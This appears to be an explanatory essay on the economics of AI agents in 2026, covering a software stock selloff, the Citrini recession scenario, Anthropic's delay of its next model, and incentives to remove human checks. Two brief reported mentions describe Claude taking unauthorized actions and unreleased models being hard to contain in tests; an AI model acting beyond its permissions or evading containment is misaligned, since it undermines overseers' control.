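In early 2026, investors treated AI that could replace workers as a threat to the companies that sell software to those workers. Anthropic had just released plug-ins for Cowork, its agent for office work, for tasks such as legal review, sales and financial analysis. Four days later, an index of software and services companies fell 4%, losing more than $285 billion in market value. *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell nearly 20% and Thomson Reuters, an information company, fell 16%.

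Software stocks lost about $830 billion over six trading days, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Fortune's *Trillion dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path* (2026) reports that bonds and loans fell too, so some lenders also doubted that software companies would keep their customers. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) called the sell-off the first example of how markets would respond to evidence that AI could replace an entire industry.

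The plug-ins were weak evidence of that. In the same month, AI failed every task in an early version of Epoch's office test. Investors were reacting to what later agents might do. Their concern was plausible because most business software companies charge per user, so they lose revenue when customers replace staff with agents. A customer may also have an agent write a cheap substitute for the software.

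The $830 billion was more than twice the $350 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in a recent funding round. People with ordinary index funds shared the losses, but they couldn't buy Anthropic shares until November. Until then they could benefit from its success only through shareholders such as Amazon and Alphabet.

### The Citrini scenario

Later that month an investment research firm extended this fear to the whole economy. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Its writers call it "a scenario, not a prediction". They imagine that AI succeeds and that the economy suffers as a result:

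1. Companies replace office workers with agents and spend part of the savings on more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million.
2. The displaced workers take worse jobs. One falls from $180,000 a year as a product manager to $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are next.
3. Consumer spending drops sharply, because the best-paid tenth of earners account for more than half of it. Companies sell less, so they cut more staff and buy more AI.
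4. Software companies lose subscriptions and default on loans from private credit funds. Some of that money came from life insurers, who had invested ordinary people's savings.
5. Borrowers with excellent credit records struggle to repay their mortgages, which threatens a $13 trillion market. The loans were sound when the banks made them, but the borrowers' incomes have since collapsed.

AI suppliers do well for much of this scenario. The company in the first step cuts its total costs by $15 million while quadrupling its spending on AI, so chipmakers report record sales in a shrinking economy. An investor who owned only those suppliers might profit overall, but one with a broad index fund, a house and an office job would not.

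Shares fell in the week after publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction".

#### Would spending really collapse?

Flight mainly objects that income doesn't disappear when a machine does the work. If AI lowers costs, either prices fall and customers can buy more, or profits rise and shareholders spend them, invest them or pay tax on them. Total demand would collapse only if wages plunged and the owners of AI spent almost nothing. Flight also expects companies to adopt AI gradually, as they did earlier technologies, and expects the cost of computing to limit adoption, because companies would stop replacing workers if demand for agents made computing more expensive than labor. Lichtenberg adds that vacancies for software engineers were 11% higher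 in early 2026 than a year earlier.

The accounting argument is strong, but it applies to the long run and the economy as a whole. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, replied with the example of the "Engels' pause" in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. Total income can grow for decades without helping most workers. Lenders also care who receives the income, because higher profits at a chipmaker don't help a laid-off manager pay a mortgage.

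In Citrini's scenario, the gains go to the owners of computing. If competition pushed the price of a $100 task down to $5, much of the gain would instead reach consumers as lower prices. That would disappoint AI shareholders but support consumer spending, making a general collapse in demand less likely. The people who lost their jobs would still be worse off.

So far, events have not followed the scenario closely. American shares did peak in October 2026, but by early December they were down only about 7%, and investors were mostly worried about AI companies' costs and returns. Citrini imagined that the interest rate on ten-year government debt would start falling from 4.3% around the end of 2026 as bond investors anticipated weaker spending, but it was about 5% in early December. Federal Reserve staff had found only small and mixed effects of AI on employment. A later version of the scenario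 could still happen, because agents can't yet do the whole jobs that Citrini imagined them taking.

### Why a working model might not go on sale

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

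A six-week delay to the new model may cost shareholders very little. At its October pace, Anthropic sells about $9.3 billion in six weeks, and it keeps nearly all of that because its existing models remain on sale. If the new model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay costs about $0.9 billion, a tiny sum for a company worth around $2 trillion. The greater risk is to Anthropic's lead, which is measured in months, so six weeks is a large part of it. Anthropic may also extend the delay if the safety work isn't finished by January.

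Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic delaying its next AI model. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have decided that caution makes a disaster less likely, or that Anthropic must have something very powerful to be cautious about. We can't tell which from the rise, because rumours that the company had found new ways to defeat encryption had spread over the weekend.

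Anthropic had held back before. Amodei said the company kept its Mythos model off the market for four months and turned away companies under Chinese government control (reported in Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The November delay suggests that it will make at least a modest sacrifice on its own.

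A longer or permanent hold would be a much bigger problem. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain in tests. They also said many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

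If the companies kept their best models to themselves, they would lose the fees customers pay to use them but would still owe cloud companies for computing. They could instead sell what the models produce, such as drugs or finished software. That might be a good business, but testing a drug would take years, and Anthropic's lenders and suppliers expect payment sooner.

Holding back the most powerful models wouldn't necessarily prevent AI from doing office work unattended. A weaker model might handle an insurer's claims well even if it couldn't find new flaws in encryption. But rivals could match a weaker model more easily, so its price would probably fall faster.

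Outside shareholders couldn't force a release. The trust has power over the board, and Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

#### Decisions the law reserves for people

The law may also prevent customers from using an autonomous agent without supervision, however good it is. European Union data protection law gives people a general right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. There are exceptions, such as when a person consents, but even then the person can usually demand human review. Since 2025, California health insurers have needed a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not just software, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

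Rules like California's allow an insurer to automate approvals but not refusals. Suppose an agent costs $5 per claim and approves 80% of claims by itself, and each of the rest takes $100 of an employee's time. The average cost is $25 per claim. The insurer saves three-quarters of its original $100 cost, but $20 of the $25 goes to employees, and the vendor couldn't collect that part even if the agent improved.

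### Does the need for returns push people out too early?

Critics worry that companies under pressure to earn returns will remove human checks before it is safe. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

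A company has a reason to drop checks too soon when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an insurer spends $30 to check an agent's decision on a claim and $100 to redo a wrong one. An unnoticed error does $5,000 of damage, of which the insurer pays $1,000 and claimants who wrongly go without their money bear the rest. The insurer should keep checking until the agent is right 99.4% of the time if all the damage is counted, but it would stop at 96.7% if it counted only its own losses. With an agent that is right 97% of the time, dropping the check saves the insurer $3 per claim and costs claimants an average of $120.

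The main reply to the critics is that failures drive customers away. Suppose a vendor that sells finished claims work earns $400,000 a year in profit from one insurer and could save $300,000 a year by dropping its checks. If the insurer would otherwise stay for five years, the vendor would risk $2 million of profit, so dropping the checks for a year would pay only if the chance of losing the insurer were below 15%. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia both brought people back after cutting too many staff. This supports the critics as well as the reply, since both companies made the mistake before correcting it.

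Fear of losing customers restrains vendors most when failures are frequent and easy to see. It restrains them less when the people harmed don't choose the supplier, as with claimants, when failures are so rare that a vendor can go years without one, or when the customer is likely to leave soon anyway. If the insurer in the example would stay for only one more year, dropping the checks would be profitable at any risk below 75%.

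Amodei argues that competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect, he says. Amodei heads a company that benefits from its reputation for safety, but the rise in Anthropic's shares after the delay is at least consistent with his account.

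A law requiring every developer to take the same precautions would reduce competitive pressure, because no rival could win customers by skipping them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for governments to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. But under such a law, even a careful company's shareholders could pay for a model that works and then see the government forbid its sale.
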